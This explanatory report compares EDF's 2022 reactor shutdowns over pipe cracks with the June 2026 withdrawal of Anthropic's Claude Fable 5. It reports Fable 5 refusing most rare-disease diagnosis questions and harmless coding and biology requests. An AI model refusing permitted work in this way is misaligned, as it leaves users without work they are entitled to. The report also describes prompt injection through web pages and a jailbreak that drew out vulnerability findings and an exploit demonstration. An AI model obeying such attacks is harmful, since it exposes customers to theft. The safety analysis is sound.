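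IRSN also had doubts about the critical depth. EDF had "optimised" the standard calculation by changing some of the worst-case loads and modelling each crack in three dimensions, rather than making the more cautious assumption that the crack runs all the way round the pipe. The calculation also depended on how hot and cold water lay inside the pipes, but EDF had few temperature measurements from them. IRSN advised caution because the margins in the standard method are useful when so many questions are unresolved. It considered EDF's figure for the strength of the metal conservative, but the figure came from standard tests, and IRSN wanted proof that it held for real stress corrosion cracks. EDF agreed to test samples containing such cracks.

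EDF wanted to postpone repairs to welds at Cattenom 1 whose cracks came close to the critical depth once it had added measurement error and eight months of growth. In October 2022, IRSN objected to both EDF's optimised calculations and the inspection behind them. Inspectors had examined only about a third of the welds, using a new ultrasonic method that was not yet formally qualified, and at some welds they could not reach the whole sensitive zone. EDF later listed the reactor as offline, with repairs to two welds in progress.

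IRSN's objection concerned the evidence at Cattenom 1, not postponement in general. According to the Cour des comptes, between November 2022 and May 2023 ASN and IRSN accepted an approach that let EDF leave some flaws in place temporarily and repair them during scheduled maintenance.

Most of the reactors that kept running in 2022 had no measured crack depth for the calculation, because nobody had yet inspected them with a method suited to stress corrosion. EDF relied instead on its ranking of pipe layouts, which put most of these reactors in the low-risk group. ASN accepted the ranking together with the strength calculations and safety studies, but it considered the inspection of Belleville 2 planned for 2024 "too late" for a P'4 reactor. By December 2022, EDF planned to replace the pipes there before the end of 2023 (EDF, *2022 Annual Results*, 2023).

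### If two pipes broke

The strength calculations might be wrong, so EDF also had to work out what would happen if pipes broke. The reactors' existing safety case covered a break in one of the four injection lines. ASN asked EDF to study two breaks at once. It then asked its technical institute, IRSN, to assess EDF's assumptions and whether the two-break scenario was severe enough to cover other possible situations (IRSN, 2022).

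By July 2022 EDF had concluded that its 900 MW and 1,300 MW reactors would still meet the safety criteria for a loss of coolant. It had not yet done the study for the four N4 reactors, but they were all offline. IRSN ran its own simulations for the 1,300 MW reactors, varying the assumptions, the model and the scenario, and found that they still met the criteria (*Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les réacteurs EDF*, 2023). IRSN had already told the public in November 2022 that the core would not melt. *Le phénomène de corrosion sous contrainte sur les circuits auxiliaires du CPP* (Clément, 2023) reported that the N4 reactors met the criteria too. EDF was still studying breaks in the residual heat removal pipes.

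EDF's studies were a strong argument for letting reactors run because they did not depend on how fast cracks grew. But EDF used realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones normally used in safety studies, which left less margin than usual. The studies also covered breaks in only two of the four lines, although IRSN had warned in 2021 that an earthquake might break several of the weakened pipes together.

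### Running under restrictions

Compensatory measures are temporary restrictions and extra monitoring that lower the risk while a suspect system keeps running. EDF introduced them on 1 April 2022, and IRSN (2022) confirms that they applied to every operating reactor.

Some measures were meant to catch leaks early. Operators already tracked how much water the primary circuit was losing, and EDF (2022) added two warning criteria, one for the change over a day and one for the change over seven days. The seven-day criterion can reveal a leak that grows too slowly to stand out in a day. EDF also used the fire detectors in the rooms around the pipes, because escaping steam sets them off.

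Operators also tried to reduce the load on the pipes by avoiding sudden temperature changes and unnecessary starts of the safety injection system. They carried out extra checks after any event that did strain the pipes.

Leak detection helps only if a pipe leaks for some time before it breaks. EDF calculated that in a 1,300 MW reactor a crack could go through the wall across an eighth of the pipe's circumference and remain stable. Operators would have time to notice the leak and shut down. But a crack does not leak until it has gone through the wall, so leak monitoring could not have revealed the deep crack at Penly 1, which measured 23 mm, several times the critical depth.

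The measures also had to work in practice at every site. After IRSN's review, EDF required every fire detector to be in working order at the end of a planned outage, and IRSN then judged the measures satisfactory. But ASN's inspectors found departures from the rules at various sites, and ASN told EDF to analyse them and make sure other sites did not have the same problems. In October, ASN's *Avis complémentaire* (2022), an opinion from its expert group, still listed the compensatory measures and the crack growth rate among its points for attention.

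### What the outages cost

EDF's French reactors produced 279.0 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2022, 81.7 TWh less than in 2021 and the lowest total since 1988. Nuclear Engineering International (2022) reported that EDF had lowered its forecast in May from 295–315 TWh to 280–300 TWh. The final total was just below the new range. On average, 54% of the fleet's capacity was available during the year, compared with 73% in 2015–2019, according to RTE (2023).

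Corrosion caused only part of this. An average of 27.4 gigawatts (GW) was unavailable, out of an installed 61.4 GW, and RTE divided it by cause:

| Cause | Average capacity unavailable in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | 10.5 GW |
| Special stops and longer outages at reactors with corrosion checks | 10.2 GW |
| Breakdowns and delays at other reactors | 3.9 GW |
| Maintenance that the Covid pandemic had displaced | 2.8 GW |

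The corrosion row makes up 37% of the total. It may be slightly too high, because some outages at those reactors overran for other reasons. Over a full year, 10.2 GW comes to about 89 TWh, which fits EDF's estimate that corrosion alone reduced its output by about 90 TWh. That loss is larger than the fall in output from 2021 because 2021 was already a poor year.

EDF had already sold much of the missing electricity and had to buy replacements at very high prices. EDF's *2022 Management Report* (2023) estimates that the fall in nuclear output, mostly due to corrosion, cut its operating profit before depreciation by €29.1 billion. That profit fell from €18.0 billion in 2021 to a loss of €5.0 billion in 2022, when EDF's net loss was €17.9 billion. Its spring forecasts had been much lower, with Nuclear Engineering International reporting estimates of €16 billion in mid-March and €14 billion in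 late April for the replacement electricity.

The Cour des comptes estimated EDF's losses from the corrosion problem at €38.4 billion for 2021–2024, while EDF's own estimate was €34.4 billion. The estimates differ mainly for 2023, because EDF had bought some of that year's replacement electricity in advance, at 2022 prices. The inspections and repairs cost about €1.3 billion for 2022–2025. EDF therefore lost roughly 27 to 30 times as much from missing output as it spent on the pipes, so the timing of the shutdowns affected its finances far more than the cost of the work.

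The effect on electricity prices is harder to separate from other causes. The average French spot price for next-day delivery rose by €166.7, to €275.8 per megawatt-hour (MWh). EDF attributed the rise to expensive fuel, especially gas, and to the drop in French nuclear and hydroelectric output. Prices also rose by €140.4 in Belgium and €102.6 in the United Kingdom, so corrosion in French pipes probably does not explain most of the French increase, although a French shortage raises prices there too because the markets trade with each other.

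The shortage shows more clearly in the price of electricity for delivery the following year. It averaged €368.5 per MWh in France, against €253.2 in Belgium, and reached €1,130 in France on 26 August. RTE saw this as a risk premium for France, since traders feared a winter shortage. There were no supply cuts, but France became a net importer of electricity for the first time in 40 years.

When EDF began halting reactors, it could not know how much capacity it would lose. In October 2021 it had planned for an average of 44.9 GW to be available in August 2022. By February 2022 it had lowered that figure to 40.9 GW, but the actual average was 26.4 GW.

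### An expected-cost rule

One way to compare the risk of running with the cost of stopping is to put both into euros per day. Under this rule, the operator halts a system when

q × r × m × H > C

Here q is the chance that the fault is present, r is the daily chance of a serious failure if it is, and m is the share of the risk that remains after compensatory measures (m = 1 if there are none). H is the harm from a serious failure, and C is the daily cost of stopping.

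The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a reactor has the fault (q = 0.3), and that a reactor with the fault has a one in 100,000 chance of a serious accident each day (r = 0.00001). There are no compensatory measures (m = 1), and an accident would cost €100 billion. The expected harm is then

0.3 × 0.00001 × 1 × €100 billion = €300,000 a day.

A 1,300 MW reactor at full power produces 31,200 MWh a day. At €200 per MWh, stopping it costs €6.24 million a day, about 21 times the expected harm, so under the rule it should keep running.

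The daily comparison understates the case for halting a little, because a halt for inspection is temporary but removes the risk until the next planned outage. If the check takes 60 days and that outage is 360 days away, halting now costs 60 days of output, or €374 million, and removes 360 days of risk, worth €108 million. Waiting is still cheaper, but by a factor of about 3.5 instead of 21. If the accident were four times as likely, an early halt would be the better choice.

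### Why regulators use fixed limits

ASN and IRSN decided by asking whether the crack would stay below its critical depth and whether the reactor would meet its safety criteria if pipes broke. Neither test included financial costs.

The expected-cost rule is hard to apply mainly because r is so poorly known. The Cour des comptes counted about 150 cases of stress corrosion worldwide, over thirty years, in stainless steel like that of the primary circuit. Those cases help to show how cracks start, but they don't support a reliable estimate of the daily chance of a broken pipe, let alone of an accident. Two competent engineers could easily disagree about r by a factor of 100, which would reverse the answer. Crack depth is also uncertain, but inspectors can measure it and improve the measurement.

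The rule can also allow more risk than most people would accept. Its simple daily version calls for a halt only when r exceeds about 0.0002, the point where running and stopping are equally good under the rule. At that threshold, a reactor with the fault would have about a 7% chance of a €100 billion accident each year. If forty reactors ran at that level of risk, each with a 30% chance of having the fault, France could expect nearly one such accident a year.

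The permitted risk would rise with the price of electricity, too. At €1,130 per MWh, the same reactor would lose €35 million a day by stopping, so the rule would allow nearly six times as much risk as at €200. This makes some sense, because a power cut in winter can also kill people. But a regulator that followed the market price would have to reopen its decision every week, and it would face the most pressure when electricity was scarce.

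The rule also treats each failure separately. One broken injection line mainly causes a long and expensive outage, but if enough lines break together, the core may melt, which is far worse than several single breaks in different years. The effect of a halt also depends on how many reactors are already stopped. The first reactor's output is easy to replace, but by the twelfth the operator has to buy power from a market that is already short, so C rises with each halt.

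Fixed limits also have a drawback as ultrasound improves, because inspectors find tiny flaws that may have been in the metal for decades. EDF argues that safety margins cover uncertainty and could shrink as measurements improve. The Cour des comptes recommended that EDF and ASNR review cases of this kind by 2026. EDF's argument is reasonable in general, but applying it too soon would be risky, since the deep crack at Penly 1 turned up after more than a year of intensive study.

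Cost influenced when EDF did the work. RTE reports that EDF postponed some planned maintenance in early 2022 to keep more reactors running in winter, and concentrated outages in the summer. EDF could choose the cheapest date as long as the reactor met the safety limits until then.

### Stopping part of an AI system

A developer that hosts an AI model on its own machines or on a cloud platform has more choices than EDF had with a reactor. Within hours, it can remove one of the model's abilities or send requests to another model.

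Suppose a developer discovers that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in web pages, and that an attacker could use this to steal a customer's files. The developer has reproduced the fault, and every copy has the same weights, so q = 1. It estimates a 1% chance each day of a serious theft from any of its customers, and €1 billion in harm if one happens. If it changes nothing, the expected harm is €10 million a day. All the numbers are invented.

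If no other model can do the work, a halt costs the developer and its customers €20 million a day, so under the rule the model keeps running. If an older model can do most of the work, a halt costs €2 million a day, which is low enough for the rule to require one. A fallback model therefore makes it easier to act on a suspicion, provided it has the capacity to take over the requests.

With several options, it is better to add each one's remaining expected harm to its cost of lost service and choose the option with the lowest total. The table gives both amounts in millions of euros a day.

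| Option | Share of risk left (m) | Expected harm | Lost service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tighten the safeguard classifier | 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Roll back to an older version | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Remove the web browsing tool | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stop, with no replacement | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Removing the tool is the best choice here because the attack arrives through web pages. It would not fix a fault that appears in ordinary conversation. Some risk remains even here, since hidden instructions can also arrive in an email or a document.

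A tighter classifier keeps all the model's abilities but blocks some harmless requests. It is most useful when dangerous requests look different from normal ones. Hidden instructions may look normal, because "send this file to the following address" is often what a customer wants.

Rolling back to an earlier version suits a fault that the latest update introduced. But the earlier version may have the same fault if both versions learned it from the same data, so the table assumes that a fifth of the risk remains after a rollback. The earlier version may also have weaknesses that the update fixed. A developer should test it for both problems before needing to roll back.

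The developer can also restrict some deployments and leave others running. A shop's chatbot can probably wait for a repair, but if a software company's agents can change its source code, the developer should remove their browsing tool at once or require a person to approve each risky action. EDF similarly halted its N4 reactors while others ran, but it chose by reactor design, whereas the developer chooses by how people use the model.

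Complete withdrawal looks far too expensive in this example, which uses an invented 1% daily chance of a theft. It would become the cheapest option if that chance were about 19%. Complete withdrawals do happen in practice, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 went out of service for all users in June 2026.

Closer monitoring is another possible measure. Like EDF's leak detection, it works only if the fault gives some warning before it does serious harm. An attacker who needs a hundred attempts to get past a safeguard may show up in the logs after ten. But if the first successful attempt steals the files, an alarm a minute later only helps the developer limit the damage. In that case monitoring should count for little in m.

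### The numbers that are missing

Developers can estimate C better than the other four inputs because they know their own revenue. They know less about how much a halt would harm their customers, some of whom may rely on the model for work they can no longer do by hand.

They can estimate q well for identical copies but poorly for fine-tuned or distilled models, at least until they have tested those models. They can partly measure m by running known attacks against the new safeguard. The result is likely to be too optimistic, because attackers will try something else once the known attacks stop working.

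Nobody can yet give a reliable value for r. Cracks in steel grow according to physical conditions that engineers can study, but the chance that someone exploits an AI fault depends on who knows about it. That chance may be close to zero for months and then jump within hours if someone publishes the method. If other models with the same fault are still running, even the halt can raise it, because attackers can infer that there is a fault to find.

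H is almost as uncertain. There are few serious AI incidents to estimate it from, and a shared fault could hit thousands of customers on the same day. They would then compete for the same security experts and replacement services, so the total harm could be much larger than the harm to one customer multiplied by the number of customers.

Since r and H are so uncertain, fixed limits like those nuclear regulators use would make sense for AI developers. To apply a limit modelled on the crack test, a developer would start with the share of attacks that succeed in testing, then add one allowance for error in the test and another for how much attackers might improve before the repair is ready. If the total exceeded the limit, the developer would have to restrict or stop the model, whatever the consequences.

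Developers can measure the first quantity and estimate the second. The allowance for attackers' progress would be a guess, much less well founded than EDF's 0.5 mm a year. Setting the limit is also a problem, because developers have no equivalent of the calculation that shows when steel begins to tear. If an attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, an attacker who can make 10,000 independent attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. Any limit on the success rate would therefore need a limit on the number of attempts, which the developer can enforce for a hosted model but not for one that people run on their own machines.

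## A commercial AI model withdrawn from all users: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, for all customers worldwide. The model had been on sale for three days, and it returned on 1 July. The withdrawal is the closest AI equivalent to shutting down an entire reactor fleet, because Anthropic stopped every copy within hours.

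### One model behind two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released the model under two names on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its models in cyber defence, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the two were the same model, but Fable 5 ran behind classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

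Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the best human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). Fable 5 has the same weights and therefore the same ability, so the safety of the public version depended on the safeguards around it.

Those safeguards are hard to get right because defenders and attackers both look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits the first, which includes help with ransomware. It also blocks the second, high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as writing exploits. The third is low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but Anthropic blocks much of it as a "safety margin". The fourth is harmless work such as debugging. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than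 for any earlier model, knowing that this would block many reasonable requests.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of forbidden behaviour, and a universal one unlocks many. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find lesser ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic had warned at the launch that more jailbreaks would be found.

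### From Amazon's report to a worldwide halt

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that Amazon told the government about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with officials.

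At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

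American citizens could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The halt went much further than the order required because Anthropic had no tool for separating its users. It had little reason to build one, since the Commerce Department had never before used export controls to restrict access to a running model. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

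The order could also have slowed the repair. Three days after the letter, law professor Alan Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that shutting out foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

The version with fewer safeguards came back first. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to it, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic and the government knew who those users were, which makes the order less surprising. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day, 19 days after the halt, and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds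 soon afterwards.

### What Anthropic and the government examined

During the halt, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. The main question was whether the jailbreak had given the researchers anything they could not have obtained elsewhere.

Anthropic found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested also reproduced the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic names eight of these models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

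These results show that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were easy, but not what Fable 5 would do if someone used the same jailbreak on a problem that only a Mythos-class model can solve. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no such ability, but its published comparisons cover only Amazon's examples. Harder problems would have been a better test of how much ability the jailbreak exposed.

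Anthropic's reading had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that the prompts were designed for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

The fault was in the safeguards, so Anthropic could repair it without retraining the model. It trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that applies only to that technique. In the remaining cases, Anthropic said, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

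The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how much more often. Customers had already complained that the first release was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that after the model returned, some of them reported more restricted coding and refusals of basic biology questions.

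*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) illustrates how much useful work cautious safeguards can block. The model refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions from RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis. These refusals do not measure the new cybersecurity classifier, but they are relevant to Anthropic's fallback, which is supposed to send blocked requests to Opus 4.8 for an answer. In all 1,945 refusals logged across the study's tests, the system named Fable 5 as the model that had responded. A company that relied on the automatic fallback might have received no answer at all.

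### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how severe the jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores to get its level. They may raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, they stop there and rate it CJS-0.

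Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while getting a model to produce an attack that appears in common programming tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding. The scores are an exercise based on public information, and Anthropic has not published its own rating.

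| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Even experts can do things that existing tools don't allow | Zero, if other models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Low, since it worked on several vulnerabilities but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique needs little effort to mount an attack | Medium, since the technique was easy to use but led to only one exploit demonstration |
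| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Probably high |

The last two scores draw on Moussouris's judgement. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that she examined the flaw and found the jailbreak easy. She also thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

Anthropic's evidence supports a score of zero for capability gain, which would make the finding CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores. If a reviewer gave it even one point for capability gain, the other scores would count too, and not all of them are low. The rating therefore depends on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new, which is what Anthropic and the government originally disagreed about.

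*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, raises two objections to the scale it discusses. The companies that wrote the scale also make the models it grades, and the scale takes no account of what each deployment lets the model do. CNAS proposes different criteria, one of which partly addresses the second objection: whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent.

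Measuring capability gain against whatever else is available at the time creates a further problem for faults that many models share. Anthropic illustrates this measure with Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021. Jailbreaking a model into finding it before then would have scored high, but the same behaviour scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for a single model, but if ten models had the same weak safeguard, each developer could point to the other nine and rate its own jailbreak as harmless.

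### Was the halt justified?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology advisory council, gave the fullest defence of the order in a post on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5's unrestricted abilities. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

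In his letter, Lutnick raised the more specific risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which is based on a copy of the letter. Semafor also reported that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

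Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could do what the report showed. It objected that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

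The objection is right about narrow jailbreaks in general. A rule that no model may have a known jailbreak would leave few models available. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. In April 2026, according to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, yet GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June.

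The government could reasonably answer that Fable 5 deserved a stricter rule because it had more dangerous abilities, which fits Anthropic's decision to give the model its strongest safeguards. But to justify the halt, officials would need to show that the jailbreak gave users access to those abilities, and they have published no evidence that it did. *The Law of Stop* notes that they disclosed no specific national-security finding. They may have had secret evidence, particularly about China.

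Politics makes the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order as vindication, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, as Rozenshtein observes. Sacks denied any link with the earlier dispute, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier, as he had said it would.

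The order's timing is a stronger objection to it than its motive. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration contacted the company on Friday, the day of the letter. If that was the first warning, Anthropic had only hours to respond. By that evening, Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other models, and CAISI could probably have checked the comparison over a weekend. In the meantime, Anthropic could have blocked more cybersecurity requests, though this would have made the model somewhat less useful to its customers. The government says Anthropic was unwilling to do this, and Anthropic has not explained why it couldn't have done so before the order arrived.

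Many security professionals opposed the halt. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter that had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June. The signatories argued that the issue existed in other leading models (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)) and that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*). Some worked for companies that sell security products and so had a commercial interest in keeping such tools, but they also understood security work. Moussouris warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic's admission about harmless coding requests suggests that she was at least partly right.

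Others in the field took narrow jailbreaks more seriously. Amazon's researchers considered the one they found worth reporting, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous. The article calls for better reporting channels but does not endorse a worldwide halt.

Customers had no say in the withdrawal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that a hosted model can disappear without notice and usually without any contractual remedy. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for the model in internal tools, sales platforms and coding systems, some of which might have switched to it automatically when it came out. The firm also warned that a replacement model might need its own validation and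 legal review. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

### How the case compares with EDF's

The two halts differed in almost every practical respect.

| | EDF, 2021–2022 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | EDF, under the regulator's supervision | The Commerce Department ordered a partial halt and Anthropic made it complete |
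| Evidence at the start | Ultrasonic echoes at two reactors, then laboratory proof of cracking at one | Amazon's report of a jailbreak |
| Extent | Twelve of 56 reactors offline by May 2022, half of them already in planned outages | Every copy of both models |
| What engineers examined | More than 70 welds from eight reactors by July 2022, with checks continuing for years | Amazon's examples, repeated on at least eight other models, and the old and new safeguards |
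| What allowed the return | New pipes, or a calculation that a remaining crack would hold until the next outage | A new classifier and the government's decision to lift the controls |

EDF had physical evidence of the fault before it halted the whole N4 family, and anyone could read the regulator's reasons for accepting or questioning EDF's decisions. The Commerce Department did not publish its letter, so outsiders had to reconstruct the case from Anthropic's statements, Sacks's post and a copy of the letter that reached Reuters. They still could not establish how serious officials thought the jailbreak was, or why.

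EDF kept most of its reactors running under compensatory measures until inspectors reached them. Nobody took a similar middle course with Fable 5. CNAS lists similar escalating steps for responding to a jailbreak: patching it, correcting the safeguards more widely, limiting access to verified users, and cutting off the public. The government asked for a patch or a withdrawal, then went almost straight to cutting off the public. Because the fault concerned cybersecurity, a temporary block on nearly all cybersecurity requests would have left Fable 5 available for most other work.

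A complete halt was easier to bear than it would have been for EDF, which had to buy replacement electricity at very high prices. Anthropic's customers could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening, though they lost some capability and may have lost some time on checks.

After EDF found cracks at Penly 1, a reactor of another design, it extended its checks to the whole fleet, but when Anthropic found that other models could reproduce Amazon's results, it treated this as a reason to end the halt. Both responses make sense, because a cracked pipe endangers its own reactor however many others are cracked, whereas an attacker who loses Fable 5 can use GPT-5.5 instead. Under the halting rule, only the harm that a halt would prevent should count, and here that was probably small.

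If at least eight other models could write the same exploit demonstration, either the demonstration was harmless, as Anthropic maintained, or all of those models needed better safeguards. EDF's regulator would have investigated which was true. The government's order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the other models stayed on sale throughout.

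## Inspecting: how much to check and what a clean result proves

In early 2022 EDF had no reliable way to detect stress corrosion cracks from outside a pipe. The existing ultrasonic check was designed for thermal fatigue, and laboratory analysis required cutting out the weld. EDF needed a method that left the pipe in place, and then had to decide how many welds to inspect with it.

### Measuring cracks from outside the pipe

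An ultrasonic probe sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the metal and picks up the echoes. In the old check, a technician moved a simple probe back and forth by hand. IRSN said in July 2023 that this method recorded no signals, produced no images and could not measure a crack's depth. So if someone later doubted a result, they could not check the original echoes.

IRSN (2023) judged the method inadequate for stress corrosion. Even after EDF quickly adjusted it, the method could not detect the cracks reliably, distinguish them from other flaws or measure them. EDF identified no defect when it checked Civaux 1 in 2011 (EDF, 2022), but given these limits, that result is weak evidence that the pipes were sound at the time.

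EDF developed a better inspection method during 2022. The new probe has 32 elements that send sound and 32 that receive it, and a mechanical carrier moves the probe around the pipe. The equipment records signals at 700 to 1,000 positions and turns them into images of the pipe wall, which analysts can study later and others can recheck.

By November 2022, EDF had compared its ultrasound readings with the laboratory's measurements of more than 50 real cracks in cut-out welds. On average, the readings were 0.1 mm too shallow, and about 95% of readings should fall within roughly 1 mm of the true depth. If the errors follow a bell curve, 3 or 4 cracks in 100 will be more than 1 mm deeper than the reading, so the 1 mm that engineers add for measurement error covers most cases but not all. EDF also concluded that the method would detect any stress corrosion crack more than 2 mm deep.

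Testing on real cracks matters because the usual test pieces contain machined notches, which are straight and clean. A stress corrosion crack winds between the grains of the metal and may return a weaker echo. Simon reported that the Western European regulators' working group called it good practice to qualify a method on real stress corrosion cracks.

EDF began using the new method in July 2022, before anyone had formally qualified it. Qualification requires a panel of independent experts to examine a technical file, and this was still under way a year later. In the meantime, only EDF's own technical committee had approved the performance figures. IRSN accepted this for a transitional period because EDF was using the method as an investigative tool. In its report on 2023, ASN similarly expected qualified methods for ordinary surveillance, but it also wanted EDF to respond to particular risks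 with inspections that might not be qualified. This seems right, since the alternatives were to wait or to keep using a method that EDF knew did not work.

The new method still could not give a clear reading at some welds because of the shape or surface of the pipe, and its images could not show whether an echo came from stress corrosion or from a harmless flaw left by the welder. Most of the echoes came from flaws less than 2 mm deep, and IRSN noted that some might not be cracks. False alarms matter because workers receive a dose of radiation when they replace a pipe, and EDF lacked the industrial capacity to replace every suspect pipe quickly.

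IRSN therefore recommended a second kind of inspection wherever the ultrasound left doubt. EDF was developing a tool that travels inside the pipe with a high-definition camera and a probe that induces electric currents in the metal. A crack disturbs those currents. The tool can enter through a valve, so nobody has to cut the pipe. But as of July 2023, EDF had not established how well the tool performed.

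Reading the images also took skill. In late 2022, contractors from four companies collected the scans and EDF analysed them itself. EDF expected more than 60 of 80 trainees to finish training by the end of the year. IRSN pointed out that EDF had revised the analysis procedure several times and needed to monitor the analysts' training closely.

### What EDF found, and why it checked welds it thought were safe

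EDF inspected 301 welds in 2023 and found four large cracks that could have leaked under high mechanical loads. By February 2024, 972 weld inspections had found a total of 54 cracks more than 2 mm deep. ASNR's report on 2025 gives a total of more than 80 "significant" cracks but doesn't define "significant", so the difference between 54 and 80 may not be the number of new cracks deeper than 2 mm.

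The 2024 figures come to one crack for every 18 inspections. That rate does not apply to the whole fleet, because EDF looked first at the pipes it considered most likely to crack.

The inspection programme also includes pipes that EDF considers safe. ASN's *Corrosion sous contrainte* (2023) explains that these checks provide an extra layer of defence and test EDF's ranking of the pipes. If EDF inspected only the pipes where it expected cracks, it could not find cracks anywhere else, and the ranking would appear correct even if it were wrong.

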